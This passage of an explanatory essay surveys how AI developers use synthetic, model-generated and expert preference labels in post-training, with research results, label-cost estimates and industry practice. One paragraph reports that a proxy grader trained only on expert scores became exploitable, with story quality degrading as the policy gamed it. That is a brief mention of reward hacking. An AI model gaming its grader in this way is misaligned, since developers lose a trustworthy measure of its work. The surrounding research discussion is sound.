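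Asking people to check mainly the labels the reward model doubts can miss systematic errors. If GPT-4o usually prefers the longer of two similar answers, the reward model learns that preference too, and the biased labels look safe. Xu and colleagues do ask people to check a sample of the safest labels, but the sample is less than 0.1% of the data. In a sample that small, a bias that made one label in ten wrong could be mistaken for ordinary disagreement.

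Liu and colleagues' search is better suited to finding such errors, because it starts from pairs on which the reward model contradicts a human label, however confident the model is. But it can find only the kinds of error that appear in the gold set.

### How few labels does a base model need?

*ALMA*, a 2024 project from Meta, used human labels to start training a base model, then had the model generate the rest. Annotators scored 4,000 responses from 0 to 10, and the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on those scores to act as the judge. They then averaged the possible scores, weighted by the judge's probabilities, instead of using a single whole number. For example, a response scores 8.8 if the judge assigns a probability of 30% to 8, 60% to 9 and 10% to 10. This made it easier to rank responses that would all have received a 9, and raised the judge's RewardBench score by 17 points.

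In each round, versions of the assistant wrote 200 answers to each of 50,000 new prompts, and the judge chose the best answer to each. The researchers then retrained the base model on all the winning answers so far. After ten rounds, the assistant averaged 8.22 on chat benchmarks graded by GPT-4o. Llama 3 Instruct, which was trained on millions of human annotations, averaged 8.25. This supports the weak form of the bet, at least by the standards of 2024.

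Training a model repeatedly on its own output can narrow what it produces, a problem called model collapse. Lambert reports that human data, a variety of teacher models and strong filters largely prevent this. *ALMA* used new prompts and restarted from the base model in every round. This helped its model keep improving for ten rounds, while earlier methods had typically stopped after three.

Even a tiny model can supply useful labels if it also indicates which ones to trust. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, trained judges with 125 million or 500 million parameters on 30% of the human labels in a dataset. The judges labelled the other 70%, and larger models trained on those labels. Each pair counted according to the judge's confidence:

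weight = 2 × (σ(score of the winner − score of the loser) − 0.5)

A score difference of 3 gives a weight of 0.91, while a difference of 0.2 gives only 0.10, so near-ties hardly affect the training.

The judges agreed with human labels on only 63% to 69% of pairs. Yet in seven of eight comparisons, assistants trained on the judges' weighted labels did better than assistants trained on the full set of human labels. The human labels all had equal weight, so the gain may have come from giving close calls less weight rather than from better judgment. Reward models scored the results, and the researchers ran each experiment once.

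The advantage was also smaller for larger assistants. When both kinds of label covered the same dialogue pairs, synthetic labels led by 9.9 points for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen assistant and by 1.8 points for a 14-billion-parameter one. Afzali and colleagues note that a stronger starting model has less room to improve, so the comparison is only weak evidence against the strong form.

### When expert feedback is scarce

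Creative writing and research planning have no correct answers to check against, and few people can judge them well. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) tested how well models could learn such tasks from a small amount of expert feedback. They trained Qwen3 8B to write short stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan AI alignment experiments. A large Claude Opus model served as the expert, commenting on each piece of work in writing and scoring it.

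Another copy of the model in training graded most of the work, acting as a proxy for the expert. The researchers trained against the proxy, collected new expert feedback, updated the proxy and continued. They measured success as

(score with the method − starting score) / (score after training on expert grades throughout − starting score)

Training on expert grades throughout raised the story score by 39 points, so recovering 35% of that gain means an improvement of about 14 points.

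| How the proxy learned to grade | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| The expert's grading prompt, with no examples | 8% | 39% |
| A grading guide based on expert feedback | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert reviews | About 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning on expert feedback | About 80% with up to 20 times fewer, or 100% with 3 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

Using 50 times less feedback therefore lost most of the possible improvement. For research plans, the guide did no better than the plain prompt, so the expert feedback in it had no measurable benefit. Fine-tuning used more feedback but achieved much more of the possible improvement.

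Written comments were more useful than scores. A proxy trained only on the expert's scores soon became exploitable, and the stories began to get worse within 200 training steps each time. A proxy trained only on the comments did as well as one trained on both. This suggests that developers who pay experts to score stories should ask for written comments too.

When the researchers were writing grading guides or selecting examples, choosing which work to show the expert was no better than random selection. They tried the pieces on which the proxy was least consistent and those on which it disagreed most with the expert. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, however, choosing which labels to correct was essential. One difference is that Xu and colleagues corrected thousands of individual labels, while a grading guide uses only about ten pieces of feedback to set a general standard.

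Replacing Claude Opus with people would probably make the task harder. Haiku and Opus come from the same developer, which may make Opus's judgments easier for Haiku to learn than a human researcher's. Baig and colleagues also found that human experts in AI safety disagree a great deal.

The remaining cost would also be substantial. The guide for stories still required about 3,000 expert reviews, which would cost about $200,000 at the $67 estimated earlier for ten minutes of a lawyer's time. Fifty times as many reviews would cost about $10 million.

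### What companies do and what they pay

AI companies use both kinds of judgment. According to Lambert, synthetic data is now central to post-training, and models write prompts, answer them, filter the answers and supply preference labels. Some laboratories train a large model they never release and use it to produce data for the models they sell. To train its Composer 2.5 coding model, Cursor used written feedback from a model that reviewed the assistant's work against a list of common bugs.

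Lambert says people remain essential at the limits of what models can do, and for creating benchmarks and their correct answers. Companies also still collect human preferences. Anthropic had production-grade human labels available for the Claude 4 Sonnet experiment in 2025, and Nvidia released HelpSteer3 the same year, with comparisons by annotators who followed explicit guidelines.

Skywork AI's paper reports that fewer than 20 trained annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, spending between ten seconds and five minutes on each. That pace would yield roughly 100,000 labels, which would cost $10,000 to $70,000 at the paper's estimate of $0.10 to $0.70 each. The true cost was probably higher, since some of the researchers labelled pairs without pay.

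Expert labels cost far more, at $400 an hour for lawyers. The platforms that supply experts profit when developers believe models need expert judgment, so the platforms' claims about its value are weak evidence. The rates developers pay are better evidence of demand, but an hourly rate doesn't show how much of an expert's time goes into comparing answers rather than writing new tasks or grading criteria.

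The same uncertainty applies to the human preference data that leading laboratories guard as an advantage. The data may be valuable for its labels or for its prompts, which show what a company's customers ask for. A competitor with an excellent synthetic judge would still need to know which questions to have it judge.
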